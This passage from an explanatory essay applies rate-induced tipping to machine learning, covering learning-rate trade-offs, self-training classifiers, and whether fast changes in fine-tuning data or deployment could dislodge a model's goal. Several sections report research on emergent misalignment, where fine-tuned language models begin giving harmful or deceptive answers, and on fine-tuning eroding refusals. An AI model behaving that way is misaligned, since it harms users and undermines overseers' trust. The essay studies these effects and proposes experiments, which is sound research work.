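Relative to the landscape, the ball comes to rest where y² = μ − v/η. This resting place disappears at v = ημ, so the critical speed is now ημ instead of μ. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the maximum speed that the learner can follow.

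With μ = 1 and v = 0.75, for example, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the lag from 0.5 to 0.21, while lowering it to 0.5 means the learner can't keep up. Only the ratio v/η matters, so halving the learning rate has the same effect on the lag, and on whether the learner keeps up, as doubling the speed of the data.

The same scaling applies to a shift that starts and stops. For the S-shaped shift of length Δ, the critical rate becomes 2ημ/(Δ − 2√μ). The minimum length of a dangerous shift is still 2√μ, because the learning rate does not move the valley or the hilltop. A higher learning rate therefore protects against faster change but not against an instantaneous jump.

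### Steps that are too large, and noise

Real learning algorithms move in separate steps, and a step that is too large overshoots the minimum. In the quadratic example with μ = 1 and no drift, the algorithm settles at the minimum only if the step size η is below 1. At η = 1.2 it eventually alternates between y = −0.28 and y = −1.39. Above η = 1.5, almost every starting point leads to escape. This is not R-tipping, since the landscape is not moving.

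Drift can even hide the problem. At η = 1.2 and v = 0.75, the ball settles because it rests on a less curved part of the slope. It starts jumping back and forth only when the drift stops.

Noise also limits the learning rate. Algorithms usually estimate the slope from a small random sample of the data, and a higher learning rate amplifies the errors in these estimates. The table shows the result for μ = 1, a drift of 0.02 per step, and a random error in the estimated slope with a standard deviation of 1. The waiting times are rough values from Kramers' formula.

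| Learning rate | Steady lag | Typical random movement | Typical total error | Average wait before escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | none | – | – | escapes even without noise |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 5 billion steps |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 5 trillion steps |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 7 billion steps |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.5 million steps |

A low learning rate leaves the ball far up the slope, close to the point of no return, while a high one keeps it near the valley floor but shakes it harder. If the noise is weak, escape is least likely at η = 2.5v/μ (0.05 in the table), where the drift is 40 per cent of the critical speed.

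Of the learning rates in the table, 0.1 keeps the ball closest to the valley floor on average, but the ball escapes about 700 times sooner than at 0.05. Someone who tuned for accuracy alone would choose 0.1 and not notice the extra risk, because escapes are too rare to affect the average.

### Choosing a learning rate when the data shift

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) analyse the same trade-off in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, for losses shaped like a bowl whose curvature is at least m everywhere. They show that the average squared distance from the optimum eventually falls to a level no higher than a constant multiple of

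ησ²/m + (d/(mη))²

Here σ is the size of the noise in the estimated slope, and d is how far the optimum moves per step. The first term comes from noise and grows with the learning rate, while the second comes from lag and shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

η = (2d²/(mσ²))^(1/3)

If the optimum moves eight times as fast, the best learning rate is four times as high. The formula applies only up to a learning rate of 1/(2L), where L is the greatest curvature of the loss, because the guarantee does not cover larger steps. Once the learning rate reaches that limit, faster drift lengthens the lag.

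*Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift* (Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learning rate should typically rise when the data shift. Programmers usually lower it during training so that the model settles. One demonstration compared four fixed learning rates between 0.003 and 0.1 while the optimum jumped to a new position every 100 steps. The highest rate produced the most erratic path but the smallest total error. For sudden shifts in a linear model, the paper's method raises the learning rate at each jump and then lowers it until the next.

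The choice of algorithm also matters. Momentum, a common technique, carries part of each step over into the next. This smooths out noise, but when the optimum moves, the slopes from earlier steps may point the wrong way. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves that when drift matters more than noise, momentum unavoidably makes the worst-case lag longer.

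Whether momentum increases the lag behind a moving optimum depends on how the optimum moves. If it moves in a straight line at constant speed, the standard form of momentum reduces the steady lag as a higher learning rate would, and the common setting of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. Momentum makes tracking worse when the optimum starts, stops or turns, because the old direction keeps affecting the algorithm's updates for about ten steps.

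Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis in *Adapt or Forget* to Adam, the default algorithm for training large models. Adam uses running averages of past slopes to smooth its path and adjust the step size for each parameter. In experiments on a linear model and three more complex problems, Adam did better than plain gradient descent when noise dominated but followed the optimum less closely when drift dominated. The theoretical comparison is weaker than the experiments because it compares upper limits on the two algorithms' errors, which may be well above the true errors.

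### Why a convex loss gives lag but not irreversible tipping

Cutler and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, a bowl whose sides steepen at a rate of at least m. As in the linear model, the pull toward the optimum therefore grows with distance, so however fast the optimum moves, the lag levels off at no more than v/(ηm). The loss has a single minimum whose basin is the whole space, so no shift can leave the learner in the wrong basin. When the data stop changing, the learner returns to the optimum.

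If two learners start in different places and train on the same changing data, the distance between them shrinks at a rate of at least ηm. Every path therefore attracts its neighbours, so a strongly convex loss also rules out tipping under Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's definition, which does not refer to the moving equilibrium. These conclusions assume steps small enough not to overshoot.

A loss can be convex without being strongly convex. The function √(1 + x²), for example, is nearly linear far from its minimum, and its gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude. If the minimum moves faster than η, the learner falls further behind for as long as the movement lasts. It still returns once the minimum stops, because a convex loss has no other valley where it could settle. Keeping the lag bounded at every speed requires a gradient that keeps growing with distance from the minimum.

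These guarantees do not apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex and can have many minima. Fahrbach and colleagues give a result for non-convex losses, but it measures performance by how steep the loss is at the learner's position. A learner near any minimum does well by this measure, even if it has failed to follow the one it started near. *Adapt or Forget* also measures performance by steepness when it drops the assumption that gives a single optimum. Such results can show that a learner keeps finding minima, but they cannot rule out R-tipping.

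### Classifiers that train on their own labels

A learner can also have more than one stable state because it supplies part of its own training signal. In self-training, a classifier labels new data and then trains on those labels. Ananya Kumar, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang found in 2020 that such a classifier can follow a large shift in the data if it retrains at small steps along the way, but may fail if it has to adapt to the whole shift at once.

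Suppose, for example, that the data form two tight clusters, A and B, on opposite sides of a central point. The classifier is a straight line through that point, and it labels everything on one side A and everything on the other B. The clusters then rotate around the point, and the classifier has to follow them using only unlabelled data.

If the clusters have turned by less than 90 degrees since the last training round, each is still on its old side of the line. The classifier therefore labels them correctly, and retraining on those labels turns the line to match their new positions. If they have turned by between 90 and 180 degrees, each has crossed to the other side. Every label is then wrong, and retraining makes the classifier fit the wrong labels perfectly.

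| Total rotation of 120 degrees | Rotation per round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 120 degrees | 0 per cent |
| Two rounds | 60 degrees | 100 per cent |
| Twelve rounds | 10 degrees | 100 per cent |

This matches R-tipping closely. The total change is the same in every row, and the correct classifier remains a stable state throughout. With the data held fixed, the classifier with swapped labels is also stable, and the boundary between the two basins lies 90 degrees from each classifier. After a rotation of 120 degrees, the originally correct classifier lies outside the basin of the new correct one, so the path is basin unstable. The critical rate is 90 degrees per round, and further self-training cannot reverse a failure.

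Here, though, the relevant rate is how far the data move between training rounds, not how far they move per day. Even a very slow rotation causes failure if the classifier retrains only at the end. It needs data from the intermediate stages to benefit from a gradual shift.

Real clusters also overlap, so a classifier mislabels some points in every round and then trains on those wrong labels. These errors can build up over many rounds. The guarantee that a sufficiently slow change is safe therefore does not automatically apply to self-training, and splitting a shift into more and more rounds may eventually make the classifier worse.

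Correct labels would remove the second stable state. If someone labelled even a few points from each cluster after the 120-degree jump, the classifier could learn which side was which and recover, however sudden the change. The risk of irreversible tipping in this example comes from the missing labels as much as from the speed of the shift.

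## Whether fast changes in fine-tuning data could dislodge a model's goal

A language model might lose a goal much as the self-trained classifier lost its correct labels, if the data change too fast during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data). No published study appears to have tested this. Machine-learning papers mention R-tipping, but Sevinchan and colleagues try to predict it in other systems, and *Position* (2026) treats it as a difficulty for time-series models.

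Researchers have measured how fine-tuning damages safe behaviour and how networks respond to abrupt and gradual changes of task. Most of the safety results have a simpler explanation than R-tipping, which is that the old behaviour stops being a stable state because the new data no longer reinforce it.

### What counts as a goal

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Builders with a blueprint are one of Flint's examples, since they would rebuild a wall that someone removed overnight. On this definition, a model can have a goal without any inner wish or intention, as long as the model and its surroundings together reliably reach certain outcomes even when something gets in the way.

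Flint also describes a program that calculates the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone pushes the state by overwriting the current estimate with another positive number while the program runs, the estimate still ends at √2. Replacing the subtracted 2 with a 3 changes the conditions, and the estimate then moves to √3. Flint's definition concerns pushes to the state, whereas R-tipping depends on how fast conditions change. A goal that survives many such pushes may therefore still be vulnerable to a fast change in the training data.

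A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use the model but change during fine-tuning. Flint points out that a robot moving a vase may cope with many disturbances to the vase, yet a tiny change to the robot's memory can give it a different target. A model could likewise keep pursuing a goal despite disturbances to its surroundings, yet lose that goal after a small change to its weights. Whether the goal survives fine-tuning depends on whether the weights stay within the set that produces it.

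Most of the studies below measure something easier to observe than a goal, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model could refuse fewer of these requests without any change in what it reliably brings about, so these results are only indirect evidence about goals.

### The argument in four premises

The case for R-tipping during fine-tuning needs four premises:

1. The weights are the state of the system, and the mixture of training data is the parameter.
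2. Some weights that give the model its old goal remain a stable state at every mixture on the way from the old data to the new.
3. There is another stable state without the old goal, and the old weights lie in its basin under the new data.
4. With the same starting mixture, final mixture and amount of training, the speed of the shift decides whether the goal survives.

If the first three conditions hold exactly, the theorems on basin instability imply a critical rate, so the model would lose its goal if the fine-tuning data shifted suddenly but keep it if they shifted slowly enough. The fourth condition matters in practice because a slow shift usually involves more training, which could change the model however fast the data shift.

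Treating the weights as the state and the data mixture as the parameter mostly works. When the mixture is fixed, training is a frozen system whose stable states are minima of the loss. But the state also includes the running averages that optimizers such as Adam keep. Many training runs also lower the learning rate to zero, which weakens the pull towards the minimum while the data may still be changing.

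A more serious complication is that minima are often not isolated points. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, note that many different weights can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. If the weights can move from one goal to another without changing the loss, training does not push them back. The old goal is then not a stable state in the sense the theorems require, so a critical rate need not exist.

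Ordinary fine-tuning also shifts the data about as fast as possible, because they change completely between the last update of the original training and the first update of the new run. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning can therefore show what a sudden shift does, but not whether a slower one would have had a different result.

### When the new data remove the old goal

The premise that the old goal stays stable is the weakest of the four. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, split the training gradient into one part that improves performance on the current data and another that preserves performance on earlier data. In plain fine-tuning, the preserving part is zero, so training restores the old goal only if the new data happen to reward it.

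A simple model shows the consequence. Suppose a single weight w decides the goal, with the old goal near w = −1 and a different one near w = +1. If a share p of the data is new and pushes the weight to the right, training might follow

dw/dt = w − w³ + p

With no new data, the old goal at −1 and the new goal at +1 are both stable, and the boundary between them is at 0. When the share of new data, p, is 0.3, the old goal's stable position is −0.79 and the boundary is at −0.34. That stable position and the boundary merge in a fold at p ≈ 0.385, above which only the new goal is stable.

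A shift from no new data to 30 per cent new data never dislodges the old goal in this model, however fast it is, because the boundary never reaches the starting position at −1. A shift to 50 per cent always dislodges it through B-tipping if training continues for long enough.

The model can also lose its old goal well after the data changes. After a sudden jump to 50 per cent, the weight moves only from −1 to −0.6 in the first two time units. It takes about five time units to reach 0, which is ten times the original relaxation time. Someone who stopped training after two time units would conclude that the old goal had survived.

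Research on emergent misalignment has found delays of this kind. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code could also give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The effect appeared consistently in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Where it occurred, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before any significant misalignment appeared.

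In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 updates and then rose sharply. The kind of data did not change during the run, so the aligned behaviour was probably not a stable state under those data, even though it lasted for a while. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) provides similar evidence from a method that suppresses emergent misalignment by constraining selected internal features of the model. The method works for one pass through the data, but misalignment returns if training continues.

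If more training on the same data is enough to make a model lose its goal, a slower shift in the data may do more harm than a fast one, because it could involve more updates. If the cause is R-tipping, slowing the shift enough will help the model keep its goal.

### Whether old alignment leaves an attractor behind

Models can relearn lost alignment quickly, which might suggest that the old stable state still exists. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned models towards aligned behaviour, reversed that behaviour with other data and then returned to the aligned data. The models became aligned faster the second time in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment.

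Faster relearning shows that some effect of the earlier training remained, but the aligned state was not stable under the data that reversed it. The models recovered only when training on the aligned data resumed.

In their theory, alignment, S, is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. They split its change during training into a driving force from the data and a rebound force from the model's own output. The rebound force pushes against whichever behaviour is already strong, so it tends to weaken a well-aligned model's alignment rather than hold the model in place as a valley would.

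Take the simplest case, in which one token (a word or part of a word) decides whether an answer is aligned, and training on one token has no side effects on others. Suppose also that the aligned and misaligned answers in the data resemble the model's own. If a is the share of aligned answers in the data, their formula reduces to

rate of change of S ∝ S(1 − S)(a − S)

For any share between 0 and 1, the only stable value is S = a. If a falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the model's alignment also falls to 0.5, whether the data change in an hour or a month. Because there is only one stable state, the model can lag behind the data but cannot tip irreversibly. Real networks could have more than one stable state, because training on one answer affects many others.

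*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models' behaviour changed back and forth with the training data. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length. When lengths were equalized, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned as the training data alternated. If alignment and misalignment were two deep basins, at least one of these changes would have been hard to reverse.

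Some results better support the idea that old behaviour can remain stable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful responses generally increased during the first one or two passes and then decreased. In the two largest models (8 billion parameters each), they ended up about as common as before fine-tuning.

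That looks like a temporary departure from a state that still exists. But the measurements are fragile. Some models learned to answer everything with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The conclusions also depended on which safety test and which judge the researchers used.

Holding the mixture at intermediate values would show directly where the old behaviour stays stable. Existing studies do this only roughly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data to fine-tuning sets that cause emergent misalignment reduced the misalignment slightly in some cases but did not remove it. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that studies have found conflicting results on whether harmless data prevent the effect, and attributes much of the conflict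 to the length of the test prompts.

### Data that keep the goal but move the weights

R-tipping requires the old goal's stable state to move as the data mixture changes, as well as remain stable. The slope of the loss for a mixture is the weighted average of the slopes for the old and new data. If the same model weights are a minimum for both, both slopes are zero there, so their average is zero for any mixture. A model at that minimum cannot lag behind its stable state, because that state does not move. Only noise or some other disturbance could dislodge it.

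R-tipping therefore needs data that still reward the old goal but require different weights to achieve it. Data that oppose the goal tend to remove the stable state, while data that reward the same behaviour through the same weights leave it where it is. A change in how the model receives its inputs, such as a new language, file format or set of sensors, could plausibly move the stable state without removing it, because the model has to do the same task differently. The rotating clusters in the self-training example were similar, since the correct labels never changed but the boundary between them had to turn.

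### Safety basins and competing solutions

A separate basin without the old goal is plausible, but the evidence for one is indirect. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two minima of the loss, one for a simple but misaligned solution and one for a complex but aligned solution. They apply a result from Bayesian statistics that scores each solution approximately as

n × loss + c × log n

Here n is the number of training examples and c measures the solution's complexity. The solution with the lower score is favoured. Suppose the aligned solution fits the data better, with a loss 0.01 lower than the misaligned solution's, but its complexity is 10 higher. The misaligned solution is then favoured until there are about 9,100 examples.

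This shows how two goals could compete under the same data. But in the formula, which goal wins depends on the number of examples, not on how fast the data changed. Ordinary training also might not find the solution that the Bayesian calculation favours.

Emergent misalignment could involve a similar competition. A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or it could become misaligned in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for signs that different training schedules lead to different minima. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varied how the learning rate rose and fell, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment on other topics.

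*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 schedules and reports no case of better alignment at similar or lower loss. Changing the schedule did not reveal a separate minimum for the narrow solution, but one may still exist, since this part of the study covered only one model and one kind of data.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for a region around a model's weights in which the model stays safe. Researchers find the region by changing the weights in random directions and testing the result. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of changes, up to a chosen size in two random directions, that keep the rate of unsafe responses below a threshold. This differs from the kind of basin involved in rate-induced tipping, so finding one doesn't settle whether fast changes in fine-tuning data could dislodge a model's goal.

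Neither definition involves training. A safety basin is the set of weights at which the model is safe, whereas a basin of attraction is defined by where training takes the weights. Training could be moving weights out of a safety basin or back into it, so a map of the safety basin cannot show whether the old goal is stable under new data.

Safety basins give some idea of how far the weights can move while the model stays safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, the model still scores at least 0.9 on average on a safety test. The paper then derives a limit on how much safety the model can lose when fine-tuning moves the weights a given distance. This limit depends only on distance, so it would be the same for a fast shift and a slow one.

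The direct test for basin instability is to train the old weights on the new data until they settle, then check whether the goal is gone. Ordinary fine-tuning comes close to this test, and it often damages safe behaviour. But a lost goal supports R-tipping only if a stable state with the old goal still exists under the new data, and fine-tuning studies have not checked whether one does.

### Why the learning-rate results do not show R-tipping

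Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, showed that the way a model is trained can matter a great deal for its safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a dataset of harmless instructions. With one set of training settings, the model then gave unsafe responses to 15.96 per cent of harmful prompts. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation cut this to 4.62 per cent, while the model remained about as useful. (Batch size is the number of examples in each step, and gradient accumulation combines several batches into one update.)

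Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. Safety fell substantially more at the higher rate in all three models and on most of the tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3 per cent of its usual value, which removed 76.5 per cent of the model's emergent misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task.

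In each of these experiments, the data changed all at once and only the model's response varied. They show that gentler training can preserve safety, but they don't test whether slower data changes would do the same.

A higher learning rate made the loss of safety worse here, which also counts against a simple lag explanation. A faster learner lags less, so a higher learning rate should make R-tipping less likely, or make no difference if the data jump all at once and the steps are small.

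Two other explanations fit better. One is that a higher learning rate may simply fit the model more closely to data that do not reward safety. This could explain much of what Zhang and colleagues found, since the models trained at the higher rate generally also did better on their new tasks.

That explanation is less convincing for the results of Kim and colleagues, who gave the slower runs extra passes through the data to compensate. Noise and oversized steps are more likely causes there. Larger batches and gradient accumulation both average over more examples, which makes each update less random. Kim and colleagues suggest that small batches and a high learning rate may pull a model out of its safety basin.

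Their most effective method deliberately makes the model lag. It keeps a running average of the weights, starting from the original model, and uses this average instead of the latest weights. Unsafe responses fell to about 3 per cent. Lag helped here because the model started in the safe state.

The choice of data can matter more than any of these settings. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with a similar-sized sample from another instruction dataset, ORCA, the model gave no unsafe responses. Zhang and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen safety examples sometimes helped and sometimes made things worse. Choosing examples that targeted the model's weaknesses cut the average rate of unsafe responses in Llama3-8B-Instruct from 59.23 to 13.70 per cent, and these examples added only 1 per cent to the data.

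### Sudden drops after a change of task

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, comes closer to testing for lag. The relevant experiments keep some or all of the old data in the mixture, so training still rewards the old behaviour after the change.

De Lange and colleagues measured performance after every update instead of only at the end of each task. They found that accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply when a new task began and then partly or fully recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits that were rotated further in each of three tasks, while revisiting 1,000 stored examples from earlier tasks. As the rotation between tasks rose from 10 to 80 degrees, the average lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent, while final average accuracy fell by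 only 6.6 percentage points.

The proposed explanation for the drop is that the old examples barely pull on the weights just after the change. The network is already at a minimum for those examples, so the slope of the loss on them is almost zero. The new task moves the weights first, and the old examples start to pull them back only once performance on them has suffered. Similarly, the ball in a moving valley is pushed back only once it is away from the bottom.

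Better memory of the old tasks does not prevent the drop in performance on them. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found a severe drop even when the network trained on an ideal approximation of the combined loss for old and new tasks. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven gave agents full access to every earlier task. All four algorithms they tested still showed the drop after at least one change of task.

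Pusch and colleagues also tested weights on a straight line between those from before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, agents with these intermediate weights performed nearly as well on the first task as the agents at either end. The weights could therefore have moved along this line with little loss of performance on the first task, but training moved them along a different path.

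This is the best evidence so far that abrupt changes in data can temporarily dislodge behaviour that the data still reward. It resembles reversible tipping but does not establish R-tipping, because De Lange and colleagues varied the size of the change, not its speed, and none of these studies phased in the same new task over different numbers of updates. The behaviour also mostly came back, so the lasting loss of a goal would need some further cause.

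Some of the drop may not come from a shift in the data. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study that found a stability gap even when successive tasks came from the same distribution. It also cites a study that found a similar effect when language models continue their initial training on new text, so the effect is not limited to small networks.

### The same change in large and small steps

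Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, varied how gradually a task changed. They studied plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning new tasks. In one experiment, a small network memorized one set of random labels after another for images of digits. The labels changed either all at once or in smaller steps, the smallest covering 2 per cent of the change.

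When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy dropped markedly after about 20 tasks. Changing them in two steps helped somewhat, and changing them in 50 steps kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. A small language model that learned a series of ciphers showed the same pattern, and its accuracy fell after about 12 abrupt changes.

Liu and Mou also prove a tracking theorem for gradient descent. If each step changes the loss only slightly, and the network gets close to the new minimum before the next step, it keeps following the original minimum however large the total change. This is a stepwise version of the theorem that slow change along a stable path does not cause tipping. It assumes that each step only slightly stretches or turns the landscape, which guarantees that the minimum survives, but for a model's goal this survival is the most doubtful premise.

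The experiments do not test whether old behaviour survives, either. They show that gradual changes preserved the network's ability to learn. Halfway through each change, the target gives every label equal probability, so it no longer favours the old labels, and by the end a successful network has replaced them.

The gradual runs may also have trained for longer. Liu and Mou trained every method on the digits for 240 passes through the data per task. If the 50 small steps shared these passes, each step had about five, and the comparison is fair. But if each step had 240, the gradual runs trained 50 times as long.

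Gradual mixing may carry its own risk, because the model trains for longer on intermediate mixtures, which could be the most damaging ones. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained networks on one task and then on a blend of that task and a very different one. Forgetting was worst when the blend was moderately similar to the first task, and less severe when it was very similar or very different.

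### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would apply the same shift in the data at several speeds and check separately that the old goal remains stable at every mixture of old and new data along the way. The data would have to keep rewarding the goal while changing the weights needed to achieve it. Pusch and colleagues' benchmark is a good starting point, because its tasks share the same rewards and physics but encode the agent's observations differently.

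The data would also have to allow a second goal. Suppose an agent first learns to collect a coin that may be anywhere in a room. In the new encoding, the coin is usually next to the right-hand wall, so going to the wall earns almost as much reward as going to the coin. The agent might keep its old goal if the encoding changes slowly, but after a sudden change it might have to relearn the task and end up heading for the wall. Experimenters could tell which goal it had learned by moving the coin away from the wall, blocking the agent's route, and seeing whether it still tries to reach the coin or the wall.

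Before changing the mixture at different speeds, the experimenters would need to map the stable states:

- **Persistence of the old goal.** They would raise the share of new data in small steps, train until the weights settle at each one, and confirm that the agent still goes for the coin. They would then disturb the weights slightly to see whether training restores them. The training at each step must be long, since a goal can disappear late.
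- **Basin instability.** They would train the original weights on the final mixture alone. If the agent keeps its old goal, this particular shift is unlikely to show R-tipping, although intermediate speeds could still cause it.

The main runs could each have 10,000 updates, with the share of new data rising in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent. The rise would take 10, 100, 1,000 or 8,000 updates and always be centred on update 5,000. Every run would therefore see the same amount of new data, so neither the length of training nor the amount of new data could explain a difference between runs. All runs would continue for another 10,000 updates on the final data to show whether a lost goal returns.

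The learning rate would stay constant throughout, and each speed would need many runs with different random seeds. The experimenters would also have to test the agent every few updates during the change, because a short drop is easy to miss. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the loss | Slow shift | Fast shift | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old goal stops being stable | Goal lost | Goal lost | It also disappears at some fixed mixture |
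| R-tipping | Goal kept | Goal lost | It does not return with more training |
| Temporary lag | Goal kept | Goal weakens | It returns with more training |
| Noise in training | Lost in some runs | Lost in some runs | Larger batches make losses rarer |

Repeating the runs at twice the learning rate would be another check. If lag causes the loss of the goal and the updates are small, the fastest safe shift should take about half as many updates as before. If the cause is noise, oversized steps or too much training, a higher learning rate should make the goal less likely to survive.

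The same design would work for a language model, but its goal and stable states would be harder to measure. Experimenters would have to test what the model brings about over many steps of a task, since its answers to a questionnaire can change with the length of the prompt or the choice of judge. They would also have to train at each fixed mixture for much longer than a typical fine-tuning run. The runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein found late misalignment had only about 40 updates, and a model that still seems aligned at that point may not have settled.

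## Whether fast changes in deployment could dislodge an agent's goal

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a trading account. A fast change in its surroundings can tip only the state that the agent carries from one step to the next. If its weights are fixed, this state is its context, which consists of the instructions, conversation, notes and tool results it reads before each step. If it also updates its weights or a long-term memory from experience, its learned policy (its rule for choosing actions) can tip too.

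### Context as the state

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the context as the state of a model generating text. The changing condition is then something outside the agent, such as how a tool behaves or what a user wants.

Farid points out that an agent's context never returns to an earlier state, because every step adds to it. Recovery therefore has to mean that the agent again carries out its instructions, even if its context still contains a record of the lapse.

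An example shows that a context can tip in the strict sense. Suppose an agent files one invoice from customer A and one from customer B each round. A's invoices have codes near 0 and B's have codes near 10. The agent puts each invoice in the folder whose last nine codes have the average closer to the invoice's own code. Then both customers' codes gradually rise by 12.

If the codes rise by d per round, each folder's average settles 5d behind them. A's invoices go into the right folder as long as this lag is less than 5, half the distance between the two customers' codes. If the codes rise by 12 over 24 rounds, or 0.5 per round, the lag never exceeds 2.5 and the agent makes no mistakes. If they rise by 12 over six rounds, or 2 per round, A's invoice goes into B's folder in the third round. From then on A's folder receives nothing new, so its average stays near 0 and every later invoice goes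 into B's folder.

Correct filing is still a stable state at the new codes, since an agent with folder averages of 12 and 22 would keep filing correctly. But this agent has tipped irreversibly, without any change to its weights. A longer memory makes tipping more likely. If each average covered 19 codes, the critical rate for a steady rise would fall from 1 to 0.5 per round. Printing the customer's name on each invoice would prevent the tipping, much as correct labels did for the self-trained classifier.

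### Whether behaviour returns on its own

Real agents don't follow such a simple rule, and the evidence is mixed on whether their behaviour tends to return to a stable state.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three open models' word predictions strayed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. Over short conversations, the gap levelled off. For Llama-3.1-8B, it settled at an estimated 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal twice.

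The evidence for a restoring force is that large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn. This is weak evidence, because values that scatter at random around a fixed average also tend to fall after a high one. A better test would be to displace the model deliberately and see whether it returns.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, came closer to testing this by making GPT-4o-mini read its own output for 30 steps and inserting text partway. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left it outside its original group of similar outputs at the end of about 36 per cent of runs. When the loop kept its full history, the figure passed 50 per cent at about 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500. Whether the inserted text has a lasting effect therefore depends partly on what the loop keeps in memory. Kaplanski varied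 the amount of inserted text rather than the speed of any outside change, so the experiment tested how the loop responds to shocks to its state.

R-tipping also requires a system to lag behind changing conditions, and some behaviour seems to lag very little. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely three models' internal activity matched their usual assistant persona. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in this measure, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how much it had changed since the previous reply. The paper concludes that the persona depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. If so, the persona is unlikely to lag far behind a change in conditions. A persona isn't a goal, though, and an agent may depend more heavily on its history when carrying out a long task.

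Models lag when users change what they want. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that models moved away from the earlier context only gradually after a user switched to a different task. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent as dialogues switched more often between types of task. But dialogues with more switches also contained more total change, and often harder requests, so the result cannot isolate the effect of speed.

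A lasting displacement can have causes other than lag. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on snapshots of a long coding session, asking questions such as which programming language they preferred. They scored how assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3, and 17 models lost at least 0.3 points. The loss was often present at the first snapshot and did not steadily grow, and summarizing the context to save space did not reliably undo it. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. This looks more like a different resting point for contexts full of real work than a failure to keep up with a change. Inserting one short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

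### Agents that learn while they work

For an agent that learns, the changing condition is the mix of tasks, consequences and rewards it encounters. The agent has recovered if it pursues its old goal again as it continues learning after that mix stops changing.

Such an agent usually learns in separate updates, so the relevant speed is how much conditions change per update, as with the self-trained classifier. An agent that learns once a week can fall behind a change that an agent learning every hour would follow.

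*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a safety rule for when an agent risks adapting too slowly to changing conditions. A simulated car merges into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness keep switching. The system forecasts how far conditions will shift over the next ten updates and divides this by the size of shift the car has previously recovered from in time. When the ratio exceeds 1, the system restricts the car to safer actions.

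Across ten random seeds, this mainly reduced dangerous moments just after a switch. The experiment compared safety methods at the same switching rate and concerned temporary danger while the car adapts, so it does not show that fast change can make an agent lose its goal for good.

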